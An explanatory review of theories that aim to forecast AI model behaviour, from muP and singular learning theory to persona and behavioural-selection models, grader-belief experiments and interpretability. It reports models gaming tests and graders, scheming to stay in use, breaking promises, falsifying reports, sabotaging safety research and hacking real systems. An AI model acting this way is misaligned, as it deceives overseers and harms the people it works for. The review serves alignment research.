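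A fitted formula can also do better than the theory. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing the learning rate for a model with 12 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion were active for each token, trained on 500 billion tokens. One method copied settings from a smaller model using an extended version of muP, and the other used a formula fitted to the results of small models. The model trained with the fitted formula consistently scored higher on two large sets of exam questions.

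This is the largest of these published tests, although Kosson and colleagues think that some bigger commercial models use similar methods. muP predicts how to train a model well, but it doesn't predict the model's motivation or its behaviour on inputs that differ from its training data.

### Singular learning theory

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. In the two-layer linear network, for instance, doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves their product unchanged. Classical statistics usually assumes that this doesn't happen. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, drops this assumption and measures how large a share of the possible settings produces a given solution.

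*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, *u* and *v*, and an error of (*u* + *v*)². Any pair that adds up to zero has no error, so the settings with low error form a long strip. If the error were *u*² + *v*², only *u* = *v* = 0 would have no error, and the settings with low error would form a small disc around that point.

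Suppose *u* and *v* are random numbers between −1 and 1. The error is below 0.0001 about 1% of the time for the strip and about 0.008% of the time for the disc. If the limit becomes 100 times stricter, good settings become 10 times rarer for the strip but 100 times rarer for the disc. In general, the volume of settings with an error within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc, so a lower λ means a roomier solution. Each direction in which the error rises like a parabola adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that makes no difference adds nothing. The local learning coefficient measures this near one particular trained network.

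Roominess matters because of Bayes' rule. With *n* training examples, the data can't clearly distinguish between settings whose average errors differ by less than about 1/*n*. The volume of such settings around a solution is roughly (1/*n*)^λ, so if *L* is the solution's average error, its total weight is approximately

e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ)

Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 12. If they have the same error, the first is a million times more probable after 1,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes this preference for low λ among equally accurate solutions as a preference for simplicity. Now suppose the second solution's error is lower by 0.05. After 100 examples the first is still about 67 times more probable, but after 1,000 the second is overwhelmingly more probable. The theory therefore predicts that learning will happen in stages, with the learner moving from simple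 solutions to more complicated ones once there are enough examples for their greater accuracy to outweigh their higher λ.

The argument applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the model's parameters at once. Real training follows a single path through those settings, and nobody has shown in general that it reaches the same solution. Even if it does, the solution that the most settings produce may not be the one developers want. For example, more settings could well produce a model that refuses every request containing the word "help" than one that refuses every dangerous request.

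To estimate λ in a real network, researchers make random changes to its weights, favouring settings with low error, and measure how much the error rises on average. The formula in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is

λ ≈ *n*β × (average error of the changed networks − error of the original)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low error. Much of this research comes from Timaeus, a group that applies the theory to AI safety. Ji and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the coefficient marked stages of learning in small language models and distinguished parts of the network that did different jobs. Researchers have since applied it and related measurements to open language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a reward model with 9 billion.

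Some measurements of large models may be unreliable. Ji and colleagues found that in such models, the standard sampling method can change each weight by several times its own size, which changes the network's predictions. Restricting the method enough to prevent this makes the estimate reflect only the researchers' starting assumptions.

Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to settings that preserved the predictions. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order, which the finished model did correctly only 59.5% of the time. They removed or altered parts of the network to find which ones were responsible, then measured how steeply the error rose when they changed the weights of each of 144 parts.

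When a part of the model became more important to the task, the error around its weights tended to become steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and steepness is a simpler quantity than the learning coefficient. A count of the directions that the data constrain is closer to the coefficient, but it did not track the growth of brackets circuitry that had already formed.

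The coefficient may eventually help developers notice that a model is acquiring a new ability. But it doesn't indicate what the ability is, and researchers haven't used it to predict a model's motivation. The coefficient also depends on the inputs used to measure the error, so two solutions with the same error and the same coefficient on the training data could behave quite differently on different inputs.

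### Estimating outputs without sampling

Developers normally estimate how often a network does something by running it many times. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate that frequency from the network's weights instead. A successful method could give the probability of a disaster too rare to appear in any test.

For a single unit, the calculation is easy. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Known formulas then give an average output of 5 × 0.399, or about 2.0, and a probability of about 3 in 10 million that the output exceeds 25. Someone who ran the unit on random inputs would need, on average, about 3.5 million of them to see this happen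 once.

In a network with several layers, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and these inputs no longer follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The simplest cumulants give averages and how quantities vary together, and higher ones describe departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output. It makes a prediction about one particular network, whereas theories of infinite width usually average over all the networks that random weights could produce.

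The researchers tested their method on networks with random weights and a width of 256. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of calculations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers counted calculations because their programs are not yet optimised for speed.

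The method did especially well on rare events. With roughly the computing power needed to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same computing power would nearly always find no cases. The method still beat the alternatives on events up to nearly 100 times rarer.

These networks were untrained and had fewer than a million weights. Training creates structure that the method ignores, and Wu and colleagues expect that accounting for it will require information about how training produced the weights. The method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which is possible for a board game or a simulated machine, but nobody has one for what customers might type. Finally, someone has to define the disaster precisely enough for a program to detect it.

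If researchers can overcome these obstacles, the method would help with shifted inputs more directly than the other theories. A developer could calculate how a network would behave under a different description of its inputs, or train it to avoid an event that had never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues have done such training on a small scale. A network 8 units wide learned to imitate one 16 units wide without running any examples, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They conjecture that calculation can match any method of estimation, given enough information about how the weights came about. If so, researchers could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The results so far are far from establishing the conjecture, and the method doesn't yet reveal anything about motivation.

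### Whether a fundamental theory is possible

Sceptics argue that if a theory of neural networks existed, capable researchers would have found it by now, after decades of work. Simon and colleagues reply that the most successful networks are recent, and that many of the regularities a theory should explain were also discovered recently. Experiments are now quick and plentiful, and the field has attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Other major sciences also took decades to develop. This is a good reply to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect one before developers release far more capable systems.

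The complexity of networks and their data is still a serious obstacle. Nguyen notes that even experimental results can be fragile, because two implementations of the same training method may perform quite differently.

Simon and colleagues answer that complicated systems can still have simple overall properties, just as a gas has a pressure even though it contains very many molecules. This is a good argument that average error can be predicted, but it is less convincing for rare failures. The gas law does not predict the path of a single molecule, and a harmful answer that occurs in one conversation in ten million is more like that path than like the pressure.

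Sceptics also point out that the networks that theorists understand are extremely primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time. For now they hope for local theories of particular parts of training, and cite muP, better training algorithms and methods of tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. Local theories can be useful, but muP was useful even though its assumptions fail for most of training, so practical success doesn't prove that a theory is right.

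Simon and colleagues tell readers who care mainly about a model's high-level behaviour that researchers will have to study networks at several levels. In saying so, they largely concede that mathematical theories of learning cannot yet predict a model's motivation.

Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, though many of their solvable examples use very simple data. A theory of data would also have to explain why training GPT-4o on the same insecure code had such different effects when the user in the examples had asked for it. Correlations between words may not be enough to explain this.

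Finally, AI systems might work out a theory of deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem, and expect human experts to stay involved. This is probably their weakest reply, since AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Their better argument for human involvement is that people can't properly oversee AI systems using a theory they don't understand. If an AI system produced the theory, people would still have to check that it was right before using it to decide whether that system was safe.

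## Theories of what motivates a model

When a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, an observer can describe this at three levels. The rewriting is the agent's behaviour. Its intention is what it was trying to achieve on that job, perhaps to please the user or to get a high score. Its motivational structure is more lasting and consists of drives (steady tendencies towards certain actions or results), values (standards for what counts as good) and priorities (which drive or value wins when they conflict). A motivation is a pattern in the model that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result. The term summarises behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

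Behaviour alone may not reveal what motivates a model. One assistant might help users because it prioritises their interests, and another because it complies whenever something suggests that it is being monitored. Developers will see no difference if they only observe the two when such signs are present, just as nobody could tell from the training levels what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. Some behaviour also has little to do with motivation. For example, a string of meaningless characters that makes a model answer a dangerous request probably exploits a fault in how the network processes text.

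To predict what a model will do in new circumstances, developers need a theory of which motivations training tends to produce. One recent theory starts from the characters in the text a model is trained on, and another starts from the behaviour that training rewards.

### The persona selection model

The persona explanation of emergent misalignment applies a broader theory. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are wary of attributing goals to the network itself, but think that discussing the Assistant's goals is as sensible as discussing those of a character in a novel.

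The theory comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. For any training example, a forecaster asks what sort of character would give this output to this input, and predicts that the Assistant will become more like that character. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, so according to the rule, training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Marks and colleagues offer this as a prediction and report no experiment on it.

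In some experiments, statements about a character have changed how a model played it. In 2023, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found a similar effect with cheating. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit loopholes, but gave no examples of it, could raise or lower how often a model exploited them.

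Assistants also have habits that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. Claude models write about "our ancestors", and one running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This is good evidence that the model draws on such writing, but poor evidence that it had such a goal, because the researchers had already written that there was one.

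### Whether anything acts besides the persona

Some mistakes don't look like ones any character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the network was trying to portray the Assistant but did it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. They may well be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because bad acting could explain almost any odd behaviour afterwards and the theory doesn't predict when the acting will be bad.

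A coin-flipping experiment is harder for the theory to explain. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out a dice probability, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, while the base model was typically close to even. Although the model was writing the user's words, the coin tended to land the way the Assistant would prefer, so post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user as well as the Assistant.

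Marks and colleagues describe several views of what, besides the Assistant character, might drive a model's behavior. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. An intermediate view is that post-training teaches the network a simple mechanism, or router, for choosing between characters.

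If the router view is right, a system could deceive people without any of its characters being dishonest. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial would be true of Bob. In the second case, a forecaster who had studied only Alice's honesty would not expect the model's false denial.

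Marks and colleagues don't know which view is right. They argue that reusing a character is an easy way for a network to fit the post-training data, so training will probably favour it. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned to play Go without seeing a human game. The theory could therefore become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, although the researchers had not noticed this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

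### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a theory that starts from the training process instead. It treats a model's decisions as produced by many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish it sees. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens that pattern. After training, the most influential patterns should therefore be those that led the model to act in ways that strengthened them.

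To apply the theory, a forecaster draws a graph of what the model's actions can cause. For a simple coding agent, the main chain is:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after release → long-term results

The forecaster then picks a possible motivation, works out what the agent would do in training if it had that motivation, and follows the arrows to see how much those actions would increase the motivation's influence after release.

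Suppose a programming task has ten tests, one of them faulty, and each test passed earns a point. An agent motivated only to write correct code passes nine. An agent motivated by points also adds a line that detects the faulty test and gives it the answer it expects, so it passes all ten. If the reward model doesn't penalise the extra line, training with this flawed reward will favour whatever produced the line over the motivation the developer intended.

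Several quite different motivations would earn all ten points:

- *Seeking reward or selection itself.* The agent may want a high reward, or it may want to keep its influence after release, which usually requires a high reward.
- *Seeking something that selection serves.* An agent with a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has a reason to score well because it can do more for its goal once it is in use. Researchers call this scheming.
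- *A patchwork of narrower motives.* The agent may have separate habits, such as satisfying whatever tests it can see and flattering whoever rates its work, that together happen to score well.

These agents behave the same way in training but differently elsewhere. Developers could try to tell them apart with an "honest test", which means credibly promising an agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

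| What the agent seeks | Response to an honest test | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Does whatever would probably score well if someone were grading it |
| Its own influence after release | Declines, because accepting could lead developers to retrain it | Behaves in ways that keep it in use |
| A long-term goal | Usually declines, for the same reason | Tries to gain lasting power |
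| A patchwork of narrower things | Depends on the patchwork | Depends on the patchwork, but may be much like its behaviour in training |
| Correct code, as intended | Declines | Writes correct code |

An honest test can therefore expose an agent that seeks reward, but a schemer would pass it for the same reason it scored well in training. If developers keep discarding models that fail such tests, they will remove simple reward-seekers and may be left with either well-motivated models or competent schemers. But scheming also puts the agent at risk, because it might refuse to do good work on safety research or mistake a test for a real chance to seize power, and developers could then catch it and train the behaviour away.

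### What selection leaves open

All these motivations can earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one a model will have. That depends on inductive bias, which here means how readily the network forms each motivation. Pre-training probably makes human-like motives more likely. A preference for simple solutions might favour one general goal over many narrow habits, but a preference for quick computation might favour the habits, because following them takes less reasoning than planning. Varied training should also favour general goals, because narrow habits don't help with tasks they don't cover.

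One argument for expecting scheming is that nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would give an agent a reason to score well, while there are only a few ways of seeking reward. Critics rightly object that counting goals proves nothing without knowledge of the inductive bias. If a million scheming goals each had a one-in-a-billion chance of forming, their combined chance would be 0.1%. A single reward-seeking motivation with a 1% chance would be ten times as likely as all of them together. Nobody has measured these chances in a large model, but Mingard and colleagues studied tiny networks where such a measurement was possible and found that some rules were vastly more likely than others.

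The theory's proponents admit that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an advanced AI system's motivations. An agent that thinks over its goals, or picks up ideas from notes left by other agents, could change what it pursues without further training. The order of events in training may matter too. If an agent gets caught cheating a few times early, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded.

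The theory may also explain too much. Its definition of a motivation is broad enough to include a tendency to close brackets, so someone could describe any behaviour as a patchwork of motives. The theory's predictions can be proved wrong only when a forecaster names the motivation in advance.

### One shortcut, two forecasts

Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like the one with the faulty test, and it learns to add the extra line. A forecaster who uses the persona theory asks what kind of character would do that. If the user had forbidden such tricks, the forecaster would infer a cheat, and cheats tend to be dishonest in other ways. If the user had allowed them, the character could simply be someone who follows instructions. A forecaster who uses the selection theory asks which motivations would have led the agent to add the line and so gained influence. Without permission, these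 include reward-seeking and scheming but not obedience. With permission, an obedient agent also gets all ten points, so training no longer disadvantages obedience.

Both theories therefore predict that permission will reduce the harm, so the success of inoculation prompting, in which developers add such permission to the training examples, is not evidence for one over the other.

The two theories make more clearly different predictions when the agent has nothing to gain. A generally malicious character might give cruel advice about a user's marriage, but an agent that only seeks reward has no reason to, unless it expects cruelty to score well. A reward-seeker, however, should adopt any harmless habit the grader likes, such as using single quotation marks in its code, even if users would prefer double ones. A malicious character has no obvious reason to care about quotation marks.

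Researchers could use this difference to test the theories by training some copies of a model on permitted shortcuts and others on forbidden ones, for varying lengths of time. They would measure how often each copy gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and how far it followed a grader's harmless preferences when these conflicted with the user's. If malice depended mainly on permission, that would support the persona theory. If grader-following kept growing with training whether or not the shortcuts were permitted, that would support the selection theory. Both could happen, since the theories are partly compatible and training might select a character who is obsessed with marks.

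Earlier experiments on reward hacking give each theory some support. The Claude model that Anthropic let cheat on programming tasks in 2025 also tried to sabotage safety research, which fits the idea of a bad character. But according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, further training on human feedback left it well behaved in chat but still misaligned when programming, which looks more like a patchwork. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the study with open models, which consistently learned to cheat but became badly misaligned only on some of the tests. A persona theorist would have to explain why cheating suggested a bad character in some cases and not in others.

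### Testing for reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether reinforcement learning makes models care about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour also changed.

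Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents from which it could learn that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy mostly used the style it believed the grader preferred, the grader's wishes mattered more to the model than the users' did. The documents described only these preferences, so they gave the model no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers included opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one preference, models inferred that everybody else must share it.

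Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to how that model was trained, not to the test, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

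They then tested four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer agentic ones.

The researchers also tested a preference that matters more than coding style. An agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

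| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise early in training. Late in training, the same belief multiplied the odds by almost 70, raising the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents. A developer who saw only the 9% rate would have thought the model fairly honest, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

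Training a model to cheat had a similar effect, though the size varied widely between models. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence for the selection theory, because Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow with reinforcement learning and then found that it did. They found the same pattern in a second honesty test, which tempted the agent to falsify reports to a regulator, so the effect may not be limited to programming. But most of their measurements came from programming tasks, and the o3 snapshots were not the finished product. The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeker, which pursues reward for its own sake, from a schemer, which pursues it to protect another goal, and the two could behave very differently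 after release.

Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic has found in its own models. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor that reads the model's activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation had been helping it to score well.

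Anthropic was less successful at predicting what such tendencies would lead to. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and is trying to remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Removing such tasks is also the remedy implied by the selection theory, but developers have to find them first.

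### Asking the model

Instead of inferring what a model would do, a developer could ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this approach on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They compared how often models said they would show each behaviour in different situations with how often they did.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
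|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' answers evidently reflected some information about how AI assistants behave, but little about how each model differed from other assistants. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Newer and larger models were no better at describing their own behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the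 model had behaved before fine-tuning.

### From choices to conduct

Researchers have more success when they infer a model's values from its choices, which are quite consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking of outcomes, fitted to some of a model's choices between two outcomes, predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. But the predicted choices were of the same kind, and developers need to know whether the ranking predicts other behavior.

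Hua and colleagues, in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, used a set of 43,960 questions, each of which gives a model a chance to express two values, such as legal justice and sharing experience. They treated each answer as a contest between the two values and gave every value a strength, much as chess players get ratings. If two values have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that the first wins is

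1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Grok-4 had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so it should choose drama over restraint 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini had strengths of 1.71 and −0.02, so it should choose drama 85% of the time. These predictions leave out an adjustment for questions worded to favour one side.

On questions the researchers had held back, the rankings correctly predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. For the models with accurate rankings, the results partly carried over to longer conversations, although the researchers tested only twenty pairs of values. The rankings were little help in predicting refusals. When the researchers rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, the models generally refused just as often.

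*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat things they prefer differently without being told to. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models tested gave donation advice that matched their preferences and more often refused requests about things they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models were less than one percentage point more accurate about things they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on complex agentic tasks.

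A model's measured values seem to predict its behavior less well the further the task is from the one used to measure them. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of possible responses with their choices between conflicting responses and with what they wrote spontaneously. The ratings carried over well to the choices but less well to the spontaneous text. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing strategic games cared more about their own payoff, and less about other people and the environment, than their answers to dedicated preference questions had suggested. Their choices in one game were useful for predicting their choices in another.

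One exception is *LitmusValues* (Chiu et al., 2026), which ranked models' values from their choices in dilemmas about risks such as power-seeking. It found that the rankings also predicted risky behaviour on a separate test of harmful requests, and that even a harmless-sounding value such as care helped to predict it.

Some preferences are hard to explain by selection alone. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to do the one they picked. They tended to avoid tedious work, seek something like leisure and steer away from questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Training could easily reward avoiding unwelcome answers, but the paper finds that the training objectives don't explain some of the preferences, including the one for leisure. The persona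 theory accounts for these more naturally, since people dislike tedium too.

### Reconstructing a constitution

Some developers train their models on a constitution, a document that sets out which values and rules should take priority. Several researchers have proposed a reverse process they call inverse constitution learning. They would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal computations to reconstruct the priorities it actually follows, then compare those with the constitution.

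Such a reconstruction would have to be more than a ranked list. Hua and colleagues' method treats a value as equally strong in every context and has no place for rules that override values. Their failure to change refusals suggests that models follow some rules of this kind. A useful reconstruction would predict, for example, at what point a model's drive to be helpful gives way to its drive to avoid harm on a request that nobody has tried.

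A model's priorities may also be hard to put into words. A list of an author's favourite words and sentence lengths isn't enough for someone to write the author's next page, and how a model trades honesty against approval could be just as hard to summarise. Most existing value rankings are based only on what models write and choose. If two motivations lead to the same choices in every situation researchers try, the ranking will be the same for both.

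## Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Motivations that lead to the same choices may still involve different computations inside the model, which is one reason Amodei and others put so much hope in interpretability. Interpretability is useful for forecasting only if someone who looks inside a model can predict its behaviour in new circumstances better than someone who has only its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested.

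### Three ways of looking inside

The simplest way to find a pattern in a layer's activations is to subtract one average from another. For example, researchers collect some answers in which the model flatters the user and some in which it doesn't, average the activations for each group, and take the difference, which is a direction in activation space. When the behaviour is a character trait, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this direction a persona vector.

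Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (4, 1, 6) for flattering answers and (1, 5, 6) for plain ones. The difference is (3, −4, 0), which has a length of 5. Researchers score an answer by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in this difference, adding the results and dividing by 5. The flattering average scores 1.6 and the plain average −3.4. A new answer with activations (3, 2, 9) scores 0.2, so it is closer to the flattering average. The third activation has no effect because its average was the same in both groups.

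Subtraction only finds patterns that researchers have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very long list of possible ones. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. For example, the activations for a Spanish text about mortgages might be roughly 2 × "Spanish" + 1.5 × "finance". Training minimises

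reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

so a higher λ gives a simpler description but a less accurate one. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it means.

A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They may add a direction (called steering), remove a pattern, or swap one pattern for another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found the pattern for it partway through the network. When they swapped it for the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

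### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies subtraction mainly to three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and making up facts. It uses two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers gave the models instructions ranging from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then asked them various questions. The reading taken before a model began its answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

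This forecast covers only the next answer, and someone could have made part of it from the instruction alone, because an instruction to be cruel is already good evidence that the answer will be cruel. The vectors would be more valuable when the text contains no such evidence.

An experiment with training data comes closer to that. The researchers used the vectors to estimate how much training on each conversation in a large public collection would strengthen a trait. They then fine-tuned models on conversations with high estimates, conversations with low estimates, or a random mix. The high-estimate conversations produced more of the trait than the random mix did, and the low-estimate ones typically produced less. The pattern held even after another language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged conversations, such as requests for romantic role-play,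 which activated the sycophancy vector, did not look like a problem to a human reader.

Here the readings revealed something that inspecting the text did not. But the researchers had to name the trait before they could build a vector for it, and hardly anyone about to train a model on old bird names would have thought to build one for a 19th-century outlook.

Adding the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning also largely prevented the models from acquiring that trait, much as inoculation prompting does.

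### The Assistant Axis

Subtraction can also measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations from answers in which the model fully adopted a role, and subtracted that average from the average for its ordinary answers. A high reading on the resulting axis means the model is acting as its usual assistant, and a low reading means it is playing another character.

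In Gemma 2, the only model tested for this, the main directions along which characters differ were nearly identical before and after post-training. This supports the persona theory's claim that characters come from pre-training, a claim that Nadaf's persona subspace experiment could not test.

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed high when the user wanted help with code or writing but fell when the user described emotional troubles or pressed the model about its nature. Anthropic describes one conversation in which Llama 3.3 gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually supported the user's thoughts of self-harm.

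To test whether a low reading predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the reading in the first exchange and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so the reading accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

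Models with high readings very rarely gave harmful answers, so a high reading is fairly reassuring. A low reading is harder to interpret. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant role, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon, a difference that could be guessed from the roles' names but not from their distance.

Developers can also predict much of the drift without examining the model's internals. A formula that used only a numerical summary of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading. Developers could therefore forecast many of the risky conversations from their subject alone.

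The axis may be more useful for control than for prediction. In a method called activation capping, researchers set a minimum for the reading and raise it whenever it falls lower. With a minimum of 5, they would add 2 along the axis to a reading of 3 and leave a reading of 6 unchanged. In the two models tested, capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But these jailbreaks had originally succeeded at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter would still succeed.

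### Whether the model expects to succeed

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal measure of whether a model expects its current approach to work. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph has a turning point where it first satisfies the rule, in this example at the dash. The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and subtracted the average activations before the turning point from those after it.

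The resulting axis separated the two groups of words with an AUROC above 0.95, even for 25 rules not used to build it. That is an excellent score for recognising the same situation under a new rule, but it does not measure how well the axis forecasts behaviour. A test on 455 problems from a mathematics competition comes closer. After the model had solved a problem, the researchers asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The axis reading just before the model replied predicted whether it would express confidence, with an AUROC above 0.75. This score is for predicting the model's stated confidence rather than the correctness of its answer.

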